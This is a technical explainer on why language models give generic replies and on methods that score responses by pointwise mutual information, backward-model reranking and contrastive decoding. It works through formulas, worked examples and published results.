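# Rewarding language models for responses that are specific to their prompt

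## Why models give generic answers, and how dependence on a prompt is measured

A language model is a program that writes text by predicting it piece by piece. Its input is the prompt (x), and its output is the response (y). A response is generic if it is about as likely under many other prompts as under its own, such as "I don't know" or "It depends on your goals and circumstances." One family of methods for reducing generic responses compares a response's probability given its prompt with its probability without the prompt, and rewards responses for which the first is much higher. Speech recognition researchers used scores of this kind in the 1980s. Li, Galley and colleagues (2015) applied the idea to chatbots in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, and others have since used it to choose words, rank candidate responses and train models.

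### From probabilities to text

A model works in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position in the response it computes a number, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a function named softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. Only differences between logits matter: a token whose logit is 2 higher than another's is e², or about 7.4, times as probable. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the prompt and on the tokens before it:

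p(y|x) = p(y₁|x) × p(y₂|x, y₁) × p(y₃|x, y₁, y₂) × …

Such products are tiny, so researchers use the logarithm, log p(y|x), called the log-probability of the response. It is never above zero, and it falls as the response becomes less likely. Its unit is the nat for natural logarithms and the bit for base-2 logarithms.

Decoding uses these probabilities to choose tokens. Greedy decoding takes the most likely token every time. Beam search extends multiple unfinished responses at once and keeps the most likely ones. Sampling draws tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, which a temperature setting can first sharpen or flatten. A temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged.

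Training comes in stages. Pretraining on a very large body of text yields a base model, which continues documents. Supervised fine-tuning then adjusts it on examples of instructions with good answers. After that, developers usually fine-tune with a reward. People compare responses, a reward model learns to predict their preferences as a score r(x,y), and reinforcement learning shifts probability towards responses that score well. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) gets a similar effect from the comparisons without a separate reward model. Training on reward alone can push a model into odd text that happens to score well, so the objective includes a penalty for drifting from the frozen starting model, known as the reference model:

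maximise the average of r(x,y), minus β × KL(p ‖ p_ref)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log p(y|x) − log p_ref(y|x) over the model's own responses. It is zero when the model and the reference model agree, and β is the penalty per nat of divergence.

### Why high probability favours stock replies

Li and colleagues trained a network on 20 million pairs of lines from film subtitles and gave it the prompt "How old are you?" The top response was "I don't know", with an average log-probability of −0.79, followed by "I'm fine" at −1.06. "Twenty-five" ranked well below them, at −1.64. By 2018 researchers called this tendency toward generic answers the low-diversity problem, and *Why are Sequence-to-Sequence Models So Dull?* (2018) connected it with over-confidence, which means that a model puts too much probability on its top choices.

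Models give generic answers partly because of the data they learn from. "I don't know" can follow almost any question, while a specific answer such as "Twenty-five" follows very few. Li and colleagues found "I don't know" in 0.45% of the sentences in their subtitle collection, which is a large share for one phrase. A model that learns from such data gives the phrase some probability in nearly every context.

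The other reason models give generic answers is that a specific answer can be worded in many ways, which split its probability among them. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) describes this effect in multiple-choice tests. Asked to choose the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3 picks "USA" over "Canada", but it picks "Canada" when "USA" is replaced with "U.S. of A.", because the rare spelling has only a small share of the country's total probability.

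Suppose a model is asked "How old are you?" and gives "I don't know" a probability of 0.02. Suppose it also gives a probability of 0.005 to each of sixty replies that state an age, such as "Twenty-eight", with different ages and wordings. Together, these sixty replies have a probability of 0.30, fifteen times that of "I don't know", but "I don't know" is still more likely than any one of them.

Sampling should prevent this, because a model that drew from those probabilities would state an age fifteen times as often as it said it didn't know. Today's chat models usually do sample, so if their answers are still alike, something must have sharpened the probabilities themselves. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of this sharpening to the people who rate responses. The study used 6,874 pairs of responses from the HelpSteer preference dataset, where both responses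 in a pair answered the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. Raters still scored the more typical text as more helpful, with typicality measured as log-probability under a base model. The fitted weight α on that log-probability was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another.

A reward model that learns from such ratings inherits the bias, so that r(x,y) = r_true(x,y) + α log p_ref(y|x), plus noise. With this reward in the training objective, the best attainable model is

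p*(y|x) ∝ p_ref(y|x)^(1+α/β) × exp(r_true(x,y)/β)

Any positive α raises the exponent above 1, so among responses of equal true quality, the typical ones gain probability relative to the others. If α/β is 2, a response that was twice as probable as another in the reference model ends up eight times as probable. A weaker penalty (smaller β) makes the effect stronger.

The derivation is sound, but the timing of the loss of variety suggests that rater bias explains only part of it. Zhang and colleagues measured the variety of poems from successive checkpoints of one 70-billion-parameter model, as 100% minus the average similarity between responses. The base model scored 45.4%, the model after supervised fine-tuning 20.8%, and the model after DPO 10.8%. The larger drop came before any preference training. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, found the same order in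 two families of open models. They also fine-tuned a base model on about a thousand examples, including thirty metaphors on unrelated topics to teach it the format. The model then favoured particular images for time, nostalgia, doubt and language. When they added one example that likened time to a sandwich, the model still compared time to a river in 48% of its metaphors. It took five to seven repetitions of an implausible image to replace the river. Fortier and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning exposes and amplifies preferences already latent in the base model.

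That may not hold everywhere. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), one version of a model lost its variety at supervised fine-tuning and another version lost it at DPO. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports models whose outputs were more varied than their target data.

### How alike current responses are

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) measured how similar models' responses are, both within one model and between models. The researchers took 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot users and sampled 50 responses to each from 25 models, at temperature 1. They used another model to turn each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together, and computed the similarity of every pair. For 79% of the combinations of model and request, the average similarity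 among the responses exceeded 0.8, where 1 means identical. Responses from different models were almost as similar, with averages from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from rival companies in different countries, averaged 0.81 and used some of the same phrases in an advertisement for phone cases.

To put a similarity of 0.8 in context, Jiang and colleagues noted that responses to unrelated requests score between 0.1 and 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, objected that any two sensible answers to the same request will share its topic, vocabulary and format. They compared responses to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them passed 0.8. The original study's pairs passed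 0.8 two to three times as often, so there is still an effect, but it is smaller than the comparison with unrelated requests implied. People also compare time to a river, and Schaeffer and colleagues pointed out that nobody had collected human answers to the same requests.

*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) counted exact matches between answers instead of using embeddings. Parikh gave 105 models, up to GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, 96 requests of the form "Name a tree. Reply with one word only", eight times each. "Oak" made up 95% of the trees and "hammer" 95% of the tools. When told only to pick a word, the models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time. Their answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories that have human answers. Word frequency does not explain the models' favourites, since the favourite was the most common word available in only 14 of the 96 categories.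 For example, "potato" is a more common word than "carrot", but it made up only 4 of the 828 vegetables.

On prompts that called for an even spread over several options, the models in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) returned the same option in more than 94% of calls. For some of these prompts, the top option's logit led by more than 14, which means odds of over a million to one, and no available temperature setting can even that out.

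Changing the prompt can do more. *Verbalized Sampling* prompts the model for, say, five responses and the probability of each, instead of a single response. In creative writing, this raised variety to between 1.6 and 2.1 times its usual level, and on the 70-billion-parameter model it kept about two thirds of the base model's variety after DPO. The stated probabilities may matter less than the request for several answers, since a plain request to list many answers did about as well in a later comparison, *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026).

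### Pointwise mutual information

None of these studies measures whether a response depends on its prompt. For that the standard quantity is pointwise mutual information (PMI):

PMI(x; y) = log p(y|x) − log p(y)

Here p(y) is the probability of the response when the prompt is unknown. PMI is positive if the prompt makes the response more likely, zero if it makes no difference, and negative if it makes the response less likely. The KL penalty is also built from a difference of log-probabilities, but it compares two models on one prompt, whereas PMI compares one model with and without the prompt.

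To return to "How old are you?", suppose that the two replies have these probabilities with the prompt and without it:

| Response | p(y\|x) | p(y) | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | 0.02 | 0.01 | log 2 = 0.69 |
| "Twenty-eight" | 0.005 | 0.00005 | log 100 = 4.61 |

"I don't know" is four times as probable as "Twenty-eight" but has a much lower PMI, because the question only doubles its probability while making "Twenty-eight" a hundred times as probable.

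In practice researchers often subtract only a fraction of log p(y), with a penalty weight λ:

score = log p(y|x) − λ log p(y)

This score is ordinary log-probability at λ = 0 and PMI at λ = 1. At λ = 0, "I don't know" leads the competing response by log 4, or 1.39. Its log p(y) is higher by log 200, or 5.30, so each unit of λ reduces its lead by 5.30. The ranking flips at λ = 1.39/5.30, or about 0.26, which is roughly a quarter of the full PMI penalty.

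Bayes' rule gives PMI a second reading. The joint probability of a prompt and a response factors in two ways, p(y|x) p(x) = p(x|y) p(y). Divide both sides by p(x) p(y), take logarithms, and the result is

log p(y|x) − log p(y) = log p(x|y) − log p(x)

The right-hand side measures how much seeing the response raises the probability of the prompt. A reader could therefore guess the prompt from a response with high PMI. If one prompt in 1,000 is "How old are you?", a reader who sees only "I don't know" should put the chance that this was the prompt at one in 500, while a reader who sees "Twenty-eight" should put it at one in ten. The identity is also useful in practice because a backward model, which predicts prompts from responses, can compute p(x|y) directly.

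Mutual information (MI), written I(X;Y), is the average PMI over prompts and the model's responses to them. It is zero when responses are independent of their prompts, and it is never negative, although the PMI of a single response can be.

### Variety across prompts and variety within one

Entropy, written H, measures how unpredictable something is: H(Y) is the average of −log p(y) over all of a model's responses. It splits exactly into two parts:

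H(Y) = I(X;Y) + H(Y|X)

The first part, mutual information, is the variety that prompts account for. The second, H(Y|X), is the variety that remains among responses to the same prompt. Suppose there are eight equally common prompts. One model picks at random from the same eight stock replies whatever the prompt, while another gives a different fixed reply to each prompt. Both have a total entropy of 3 bits, so their outputs would look equally varied to someone who couldn't see the prompts. For the random model, all 3 bits are H(Y|X) and mutual information is zero. For the fixed model, all 3 bits are mutual information and H(Y|X) is zero.

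In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) applied this identity to language models trained with reinforcement learning and found that the random pattern does occur. Reasoning can stay varied within each prompt while it stops depending on the prompt. They named this failure template collapse.

The sameness in *Artificial Hivemind* and the one-word census is of the opposite kind, a shortage of H(Y|X), the variety among responses to the same prompt. Responses to different requests scored only 0.1 to 0.2 in similarity, so those models were plainly following the topic. "Oak" is a near-perfect clue to its prompt. If neither "oak" nor "hornbeam" turns up under any of Parikh's other 95 requests, then p(y) averaged over the 96 requests is p(y|x)/96 for both words, and both have a PMI of log 96, or 4.56. A reward for PMI would therefore be the same for both, although nearly every model names the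 oak and hardly any names the hornbeam. With λ below 1, "oak" would score higher. The strongest recent evidence of dullness therefore concerns a problem that these methods do not directly treat, and anyone claiming that they make a model more "diverse" needs to state which of the two kinds of variety rose.

### What counts as specific depends on the comparison

PMI also does not measure whether a response is true. "Twenty-eight" scores 4.61 even if the speaker is forty. A high score does not guarantee relevance either. A response that merely repeats the question is very improbable without that question, so it scores high while answering nothing. Correct answers can also score badly. PMI can never exceed −log p(y), which is 4.61 for "I don't know" in the example. Even if the speaker truly did not know, and the model were completely certain of that reply, it would only match the score of "Twenty-eight"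 given a probability of half of one per cent.

The result depends heavily on how p(y), the contrast condition, is estimated. Strictly, p(y) is the average of p(y|x′) over the other prompts x′ that a model might receive. Oyama, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors*, distinguish this average from a substitute that they and many others use because it takes less computation, which is to run the model with an empty prompt. The two can reward different things. When the contrast is an empty prompt, a response may score higher simply because it reads like a reply and the real prompt gives it something to reply to. That advantage cancels when the contrast is other prompts, since the response then follows a prompt in both conditions.

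Holtzman and colleagues found probabilities estimated from an empty context too erratic to use, so they used a short cue from the task instead. To score "it was 3 a.m." as an ending for "The bar closed because", they divided its probability after the full prompt by its probability after "because" alone. With the largest GPT-3 model, this raised accuracy on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, from 33.2% to 58.0%. It lowered accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing how a passage continues, from 57.6% to 53.5%. Averaging each option's log-probability over its length gave 77.2% on the same test.

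When the comparison prompts are more similar to the original, a response must fit the original more closely to score well. As an answer to "How old are you?", "Twenty-eight" looks highly specific when the comparison prompts are about the weather, but it loses most of that advantage against "How many chairs do we need?", which it could also answer. "I'm twenty-eight years old" would keep the advantage. The comparison can also keep the question fixed and remove or swap only the user context (c), such as a profile of the person asking. The average score then becomes conditional mutual information, I(Y;C|X), which measures how much responses reveal about that person once the question is known. It rises as readily when a model adapts its account of the facts to a user's politics as when it adapts a diet plan to a user's allergy.

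## Choosing replies by mutual information in dialogue models

### From speech recognition to chatbots

In 1986 the IBM researchers Bahl, Brown, de Souza and Mercer proposed maximum mutual information (MMI) as a criterion for training speech recognisers. Recognisers of that period contained a statistical model of how words sound, which developers usually fitted by making each recording as probable as possible given its correct transcript. This is little help if the recording becomes just as probable given a wrong transcript. MMI also subtracts the log of the recording's overall probability across all transcripts, so the model's score improves only when the correct transcript explains the recording better than the others do.

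Li and colleagues applied the criterion to conversation almost thirty years later, but used mutual information only to pick the response. They trained their networks in the ordinary way, to maximise log p(y|x), because training on mutual information directly looked difficult and would have required a new run for every change in the penalty weight λ. Their networks were sequence-to-sequence models, an older design than today's chat models, in which one part reads the prompt and another writes the response. Li and colleagues tested two ways of computing the score, which they named MMI-antiLM and MMI-bidi.

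### Subtracting a language model while decoding

MMI-antiLM decodes directly with the penalised score log p(y|x) − λ log p(y). The dialogue model predicts each token from the prompt and the response so far, while a plain language model running alongside it uses only the response so far. Beam search ranks partial responses by the dialogue model's log-probability minus λ times the language model's, so the penalty affects the response from its first word.

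A language model gives high probability to all fluent text, not just to stock phrases, so the penalty also lowers the scores of grammatical replies. In theory a λ below 1 should prevent any harm, because an ungrammatical sentence should lose more from its lower log p(y|x) than it gains from its smaller penalty. For example, if both models give "about" a probability of 0.9 after "we need to talk", then with λ at 0.5 it scores −0.11 + 0.05, or roughly −0.05. A nonsensical word to which both models give a probability of one in a million scores far lower, at −13.8 + 6.9 = −6.9.

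This fails if the two models disagree about very unlikely words, which they have seen least in training. If the dialogue model gives a nonsensical word a probability of one in a thousand and the language model gives it one in a billion, the score is −6.9 + 10.4 = 3.5, and the system picks the nonsensical word. Li and colleagues found that their system selected ungrammatical responses that p(y|x) had not penalised enough.

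They therefore applied the penalty only to the first K tokens:

score = log p(y|x) − λ [log p(y₁) + log p(y₂|y₁) + … + log p(y_K|y₁ … y_K₋₁)]

They penalized only the first few words for two reasons. Those words largely determine the rest of a response, so penalizing them does the most to steer it away from a stock phrase. The prompt's influence on their networks also faded as the response grew, so the subtracted language model came to dominate, and the ungrammatical stretches tended to come late in long sentences. Tapering the penalty off gradually worked no better than stopping it suddenly. Because every extra token lowers log p(y|x), they also added a length bonus and tuned its size together with λ on separate conversations.

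### Reranking with a backward model

MMI-bidi comes from the same score by Bayes' rule, which gives log p(y) = log p(y|x) + log p(x) − log p(x|y). Put the right-hand side in place of log p(y), and the score becomes

(1 − λ) log p(y|x) + λ log p(x|y) − λ log p(x)

Li and colleagues dropped the last term because it is the same for every response to a given prompt and so can't affect the ranking. The rest is a weighted average of the log-probability of the response given the prompt, with weight 1 − λ, and the log-probability of the prompt given the response, with weight λ.

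The second requires a complete response, so beam search can't use it token by token. Li and colleagues first ran an ordinary beam search on p(y|x), keeping 200 unfinished responses at each step and collecting the finished ones in a list. Then they computed p(x|y) for every response on the list with a backward model, which was the same kind of network trained on the same conversations with prompts and responses swapped. They chose the response with the highest weighted score, which again included a length bonus.

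The two versions would agree if all the models were perfect and the search were exhaustive. In practice, MMI-bidi can only choose from responses that an ordinary search has found. This keeps its output grammatical, but MMI-bidi can't find a specific response that the search missed.

### What Li and colleagues measured

The researchers trained one set of models on 23 million Twitter conversations and another on film subtitles. They measured quality with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how many short word sequences a response shares with responses that people wrote. They measured variety with distinct-2, the number of different two-word sequences divided by the total number of words.

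| System | Twitter BLEU | Twitter distinct-2 | Subtitles BLEU | Subtitles distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 4.31 | 0.107 | 1.28 | 0.014 |
| MMI-antiLM | 4.86 | 0.175 | 1.74 | 0.066 |
| MMI-bidi | 5.22 | 0.270 | 1.44 | 0.030 |

On Twitter, reranking with the backward model did best and raised distinct-2 to two and a half times its original level. Each system gave one response per prompt, so distinct-2 measures variety across prompts, the kind mutual information measures, but not whether the responses fit their prompts. An older system that treated replying as machine translation had a distinct-2 of 0.351, higher than either MMI version, but its BLEU was only 3.60.

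BLEU is also a weak guide. All of these scores are very low, because a good response can share no words with the ones people wrote. Li and colleagues cited evidence that BLEU tracks human judgement of conversation reasonably well, but *What makes a good conversation?* (See, Roller and colleagues, 2019) cited later work that found little or no correlation. The Twitter test set also favoured the new methods somewhat, because its compilers had selected partly for interesting responses, which a system that produces dull ones is bound to miss.

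In the sampled responses, the baseline trained on subtitles answered "How much time do you have here?" with "I don't know", while MMI-antiLM gave the more specific answer "Not long enough. Sorry, sir." But MMI-antiLM replied to "I'm losing my grip" with "I'm the only one in the world", which isn't a stock phrase but has no clear connection with the prompt.

Li and colleagues took 1,000 Twitter prompts and had five judges compare each pair of responses. MMI-bidi beat the baseline by an average of 0.11 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.14) and greedy decoding by 0.08. The judges were told to prefer the response that was more specific to the conversation over the more generic one, so the result confirms that people can see the added specificity, but not that they would have preferred it without the instruction. In a separate test with no such instruction, judges gave MMI-bidi an average of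 3.84 out of 5 for overall quality, but nobody rated the baseline for comparison.

### When every candidate is dull

On subtitles the order of the two methods was reversed, and MMI-antiLM did much better. The baseline's responses there were exceptionally dull, and four strings made up 32% of them: "Oh my god", a line rejecting something as a bad idea, "I don't know", and "I don't know what you are talking about". Its candidate lists were similarly dull. For "what is your name", the three most likely responses were "I don't know.", "I don't know!" and "I don't know, sir." A backward model gives these three similar scores because the prompt is about equally hard to guess from each. "My name is Robert" ranked much lower, and reranking can select it only if the list is long enough to include it. MMI-antiLM avoids this problem because its penalty changes which responses the search finds.

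Jiwei Li's dissertation, *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020), traces the problem to beam search, whose candidates often differ only in punctuation or word endings. At each step, the search extends every unfinished response with its most likely next tokens and keeps the best of all the results, so variants of one good beginning can fill the whole list. Li instead ranks the continuations of each beginning separately and subtracts a fixed amount from a continuation's score for each place down the ranking. Suppose "he is" and "he has" both score slightly better than "it is". After the subtraction, "it is" can overtake "he has", because "it is" is the best continuation of "it" and "he has" is only the second-best continuation of "he". The final list then contains responses with different beginnings.

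Sampling is another way to get varied candidates. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019) at Microsoft used it in *DialoGPT*, with a model built on GPT-2 and trained on 147 million exchanges from Reddit. They drew 16 responses to each prompt, choosing every token at random from the ten most likely. They then used a backward model of the same size, 345 million parameters, to pick the response from which the prompt was easiest to predict. The ranking ignored the forward probability, which had already shaped the candidates because likely responses turn up more often in a sample.

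Reranking raised the model's distinct-2 from 26% to 46% and lowered its BLEU score from 4.56 to 3.94. Three judges compared the responses to each of 2,000 prompts, answering separate questions about relevance, informativeness and how human the response seemed. They found the reranked response more relevant in 52% of judgements and the ordinary one more relevant in 40%, with the rest neutral. For informativeness, the figures were 54% and 41%. The reranked responses also beat those written by real Reddit users on relevance, 48% to 43%, possibly because many of the real ones were eccentric or relied on internet jokes that the judges didn't know.

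This is better evidence than the earlier human test, because the judges answered a separate question about relevance and weren't told to favour specific responses. Length and sampling could still explain part of the preference. Reranked responses averaged 17 words against 12 for the ordinary ones, and a longer response has more room to seem relevant and informative. The comparison also changed both sampling and reranking, without testing a response picked at random from the 16. When the same team used the backward score as a training reward, the model ended up just repeating the prompt.

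### How much specificity people like

Unlike those two studies, See and colleagues varied the amount of specificity to find where people stop liking it. Their chatbot talked about hobbies, jobs and other personal details. They defined specificity as the rarity of a response's words, scored from 0 to 1, with higher scores for words that appear in fewer training responses. As the chatbot wrote, they added a multiple of each candidate word's rarity to that word's log-probability. More than a hundred people per setting then held a six-turn conversation with the chatbot and rated it from 1 to 4.

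| Weight on rare words | Average rarity | Enjoyment | Made sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.11 | 2.43 | 3.33 |
| −4 | 0.15 | 2.78 | 3.56 |
| 0 | 0.18 | 2.89 | 3.68 |
| 4 | 0.21 | 2.99 | 3.63 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 2.96 | 3.50 |
| 8 | 0.40 | 2.40 | 2.91 |
| Human partner | 0.21 | 3.31 | 3.84 |

Enjoyment was highest at a weight of 4, where the chatbot's words were as rare as a person's. The differences among 0, 4 and 6 are small compared with the spread of the ratings, so the exact peak is uncertain, but enjoyment clearly fell at both ends of the range. The paper's example replies to someone studying law show why. The chatbot replied "Oh" at a weight of −5 and "That sounds like a lot of fun!" at 0. At 3 it added a question about how long the person had been studying, and at 7 it wrote "I majored in practising my spiritual full time philosophy test."

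People's interest in the chatbot did not match their enjoyment of it. When See and colleagues showed people two conversations and asked which speaker was more interesting, the version with a weight of 6 won 84% of comparisons against the version with no weight, and the version with a weight of 4 won 76%. People found the chatbot more interesting even when its words were rarer than those in human speech and it made less sense. Stopping the chatbot from repeating itself raised enjoyment from 2.35 to 2.89, several times the gain from rarer words.

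Word rarity resembles −log p(y) without the log p(y|x) that ties a response to what the other person said. See and colleagues also tried to make responses depend more on the prompt, by favouring words similar in meaning to the other person's last message. None of the settings they tested was better than leaving this control off. A moderate setting lowered the rating for making sense from 3.73 to 3.49, and people thought the chatbot a slightly worse listener, although the researchers' own reading of 100 examples had suggested that it ignored its partner less often. Similarity of topic is only a crude stand-in for PMI, so this result doesn't count directly against MMI reranking, but it does show that people may not reward a response for referring more closely to what they said, particularly if the wording suffers. Chatbot developers continued to aim for specificity, and Google later had people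 rate it in the chatbots Meena and LaMDA.

### Reranking with models from 2024 to 2026

Researchers still use both of Li's formulas, mostly to choose among candidates without training a model on human labels. The results are positive, but mainly in comparison with simple alternatives such as taking the first response.

In *Time-Reversal Provides Unsupervised Feedback to LLMs*, Yerram, Madhavan and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind trained a backward model on text with the tokens in reverse order. They sampled 16 responses from Gemini Pro 1.0 to each of the 805 prompts in AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a GPT-4 model judges whether a response is better than GPT-4's own. The win rates below are adjusted for length, which matters because DialoGPT's reranker chose long responses.

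| How the response was chosen | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single response, no choice | 24.4% |
| Highest p(y\|x) under Gemini itself | 27.1% |
| Highest p(y\|x) under a second forward model | 24.3% |
| Highest p(x\|y), forward model prompted to predict the question | 29.2% |
| Highest p(x\|y), model trained on reversed text | 32.4% |

The second forward model came from the same model family and training data as the backward one, so consulting another model doesn't by itself explain the gain. Scoring the prompt given the response gained about five points over scoring the response given the prompt, and training on reversed text added about three more. But AlpacaEval measures overall preference, and Yerram and colleagues did not count how many generic responses the method removed.

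They also worked out what the two kinds of score do when they serve as a reward with a limit on KL divergence, a situation that choosing the best of many samples approximates. Rewarding log p(y|x) only sharpens the original probabilities, as raters' preference for typical text does. Rewarding log p(x|y) leads instead to

p*(y|x) ∝ p(y|x) × p(x|y)^α

Here α depends on the limit. By Bayes' rule, the right-hand side is proportional to p(y|x)^(1+α) / p(y)^α, which ranks responses exactly as Li's score does with λ = α/(1+α). This λ is below 1 however large α is. Reranking samples by the backward score alone therefore applies less than the full PMI penalty, because sampling has already favoured likely responses.

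The direction matters even more when the candidates' initial probabilities differ greatly. Yerram and colleagues tested ways of finding medical papers that answer questions written in everyday English. Ranking papers by their probability given the question scored 3.9 out of 100 on a standard measure of ranking quality, while ranking them by the probability of the question given the paper scored 43.2 with the reversed model. A technical abstract is improbable after any simple question, so its probability mainly reflects how technical it is.

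Yin, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *LEDOM*, applied the MMI-bidi formula to mathematics. They used a backward model with 7 billion parameters to choose among 64 solutions from each of three models specialised in mathematics. The strongest of these, QwenMath, solved 78.0% of 500 competition problems with greedy decoding, 73.9% with a random choice among the 64, and 80.8% with reranking. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, reranking raised its accuracy from 16.7% to 23.3%, a gain of two problems. Before fine-tuning on mathematics, the backward model answered fewer than 2% of a set of school-level problems correctly, so a model can help to select solutions without being able to produce them.

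Yin and colleagues offer a proof that the method penalises made-up reasoning, but the proof assumes the point in question, that such reasoning makes the problem harder to reconstruct. Their case studies support this assumption for solutions that ignore a condition in the problem, since a backward model has trouble predicting a condition that the solution never uses. A solution that uses every condition but makes an arithmetic slip should be much harder to catch. The comparison also left out verifiers, which are models trained on labelled solutions to recognise correct ones. The method also takes a lot of computation, because each of the 64 candidates needs its own pass through the backward model, and Yin and colleagues say each pass takes about as much computation as a forward pass.

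*Pragmatic Reasoning improves LLM Code Generation* (2025) describes an established method of ranking programs by both their probability given the instruction and the instruction's probability given the program, and identifies it as a form of maximum mutual information. Programmers can get stronger evidence by running the code. *Execution-Anchored Hallucination Calibration Reranking for Verilog Code Generation* (2026) sorts current reranking methods into four groups, based on the program's likelihood, its similarity in meaning to the request, test results, and the verdict of a language model acting as judge. None of these groups includes backward models.

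The subtraction in MMI-antiLM is still useful for picking from a fixed list of replies. In *System X*, Bukhari, Khalid and Aamir (2026) tested small models, with 600 million parameters, on finding a human customer-service agent's actual reply among 100 candidates. Ranking by likelihood favoured lines like "is there anything else I can help you with?", and the best model put the right reply first in only 2.2% of 500 cases, compared with 1% by chance. When the researchers subtracted each candidate's log-probability given an empty conversation, using the full penalty of λ = 1, the figure rose to 15.0%. Part of the difference may come from length, because the 2.2% is for log-probability averaged per token. Models trained specifically to retrieve replies reached about 22% on this task under a somewhat different procedure. Agents had written all the candidates, so the list always contained at least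 one specific reply, which avoided the problem of uniformly dull candidates.

An empty conversation is only a substitute for the average over other prompts. *PromptNCE* (2026) avoids it by showing a language model the true label for a text among distractors drawn at random from p(y), and having the model say which one belongs. The probability that an ideal guesser would give candidate yᵢ is

exp(PMI(x; yᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(PMI(x; yⱼ))

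The guesser's probabilities are the softmax of the candidates' PMI scores. A label that is common everywhere gets no advantage from its frequency, because it appears just as often among the distractors.

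## Contrastive decoding: subtracting a weaker model's predictions

Contrastive decoding subtracts the predictions of a weaker model, which can usually see the prompt, unlike the language model used in MMI-antiLM. Xiang Lisa Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) introduced the method in *Contrastive Decoding*, calling the large model the expert and the small one the amateur. Large models sometimes repeat themselves or drift off topic, and small models do so more often. Text that is much more likely under the expert than under the amateur should therefore have fewer of these faults. The method needs no training, only two models that divide text into the same tokens.

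### One decoding step

At each position, a token's score is

score = log p_expert(token) − log p_amateur(token)

and only tokens that pass a plausibility cut-off can compete:

p_expert(token) ≥ α × (the expert's highest probability for any token)

Here α is a number between 0 and 1, which Li and colleagues set to 0.1. Suppose the prompt is "How old are you?" and the two models give these probabilities for the first token of the response:

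| Token | Expert | Amateur | Score | Passes the cut-off? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I" (as in "I don't know") | 0.50 | 0.60 | −0.18 | yes |
| "Twenty" | 0.20 | 0.05 | 1.39 | yes |
| "Old" | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.69 | yes |
| "Seventeen" | 0.03 | 0.005 | 1.79 | no |
| "xylem" | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻¹² | 9.21 | no |

The expert's top token has a probability of 0.50, so the cut-off is 0.05, and "Twenty" is chosen. Without the cut-off, the choice would be "xylem", which is extremely unlikely under both models but 10,000 times more likely under the expert. Li and colleagues report a real case with the token "NetMessage", which had a probability of 3 × 10⁻⁹ under the expert and 8 × 10⁻¹⁴ under the amateur. Its score of 10.6 was the highest of any token. Because of the same fault, MMI-antiLM applied its penalty only to the first few words. The cut-off works at every position, so the penalty can apply to the whole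 response.

The cut-off also prevents bad continuations from beating obvious ones. The models' vocabulary splits "unicorn" into "unic" and "orn", and after "unic" both models give "orn" a probability of about 0.99. Its score is therefore only 0.0006, and many bad continuations would score higher. None of them has a probability of even a tenth of 0.99, so "orn" is the only candidate left. The drawback is that the cut-off can also rule out sensible answers, such as "Seventeen", which scores better than "Twenty" but is excluded because the expert gives it only 3%.

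O'Brien and Lewis (2023), in *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, added a setting for the strength of the penalty:

score = (1 + β) × expert logit − β × amateur logit

The cut-off stays the same, and tokens are ranked by log p_expert + β × (log p_expert − log p_amateur), where β is unrelated to the KL penalty. Setting β = 0 gives ordinary decoding, and a very large β gives the original method. Dividing the formula by 1 + β gives the penalised score with λ = β/(1 + β), so the usual setting of β = 0.5 corresponds to λ = 1/3, a much milder penalty than the original. In the example, "I" still ranks above "Twenty" at β = 0.5, and "Twenty" overtakes it at about 0.58. Even without a cut-off, "xylem" would rank first only with a β above 2, which fits O'Brien and Lewis's finding that α hardly matters while β stays below 1.

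### Results on open-ended text

Li and colleagues gave models the first 32 words of Wikipedia articles, news reports and stories, and had them write 256 more tokens. The experts were GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, and OPT models with up to 13 billion. The amateurs were the smallest models of the same families, with about a hundred million. The comparison methods included nucleus sampling, which draws from the most likely tokens that together hold 95% of the probability. These are the Wikipedia results for the largest expert:

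| Method | Diversity | MAUVE | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.63 |
| Nucleus sampling | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.55 |
| Contrastive decoding | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.69 |

Diversity here means the absence of repeated phrases within one text, not variety across prompts or among responses to the same prompt. MAUVE compares a set of machine texts with a set of human texts, and coherence is the similarity between the embeddings of the prompt and the continuation. Greedy decoding achieves more than half of contrastive decoding's gain in coherence over nucleus sampling, but its text is too repetitive to be useful.

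Human judges also found the contrastive text more coherent. With GPT-2 XL on Wikipedia, they chose it over the nucleus-sampled text in 71% of pairs and chose the nucleus-sampled text in 20%. With the largest OPT model, the split was 56% to 24%. The advantage in fluency was smaller, and for GPT-2 XL's stories the judges favored the nucleus-sampled text, 49% to 40%.

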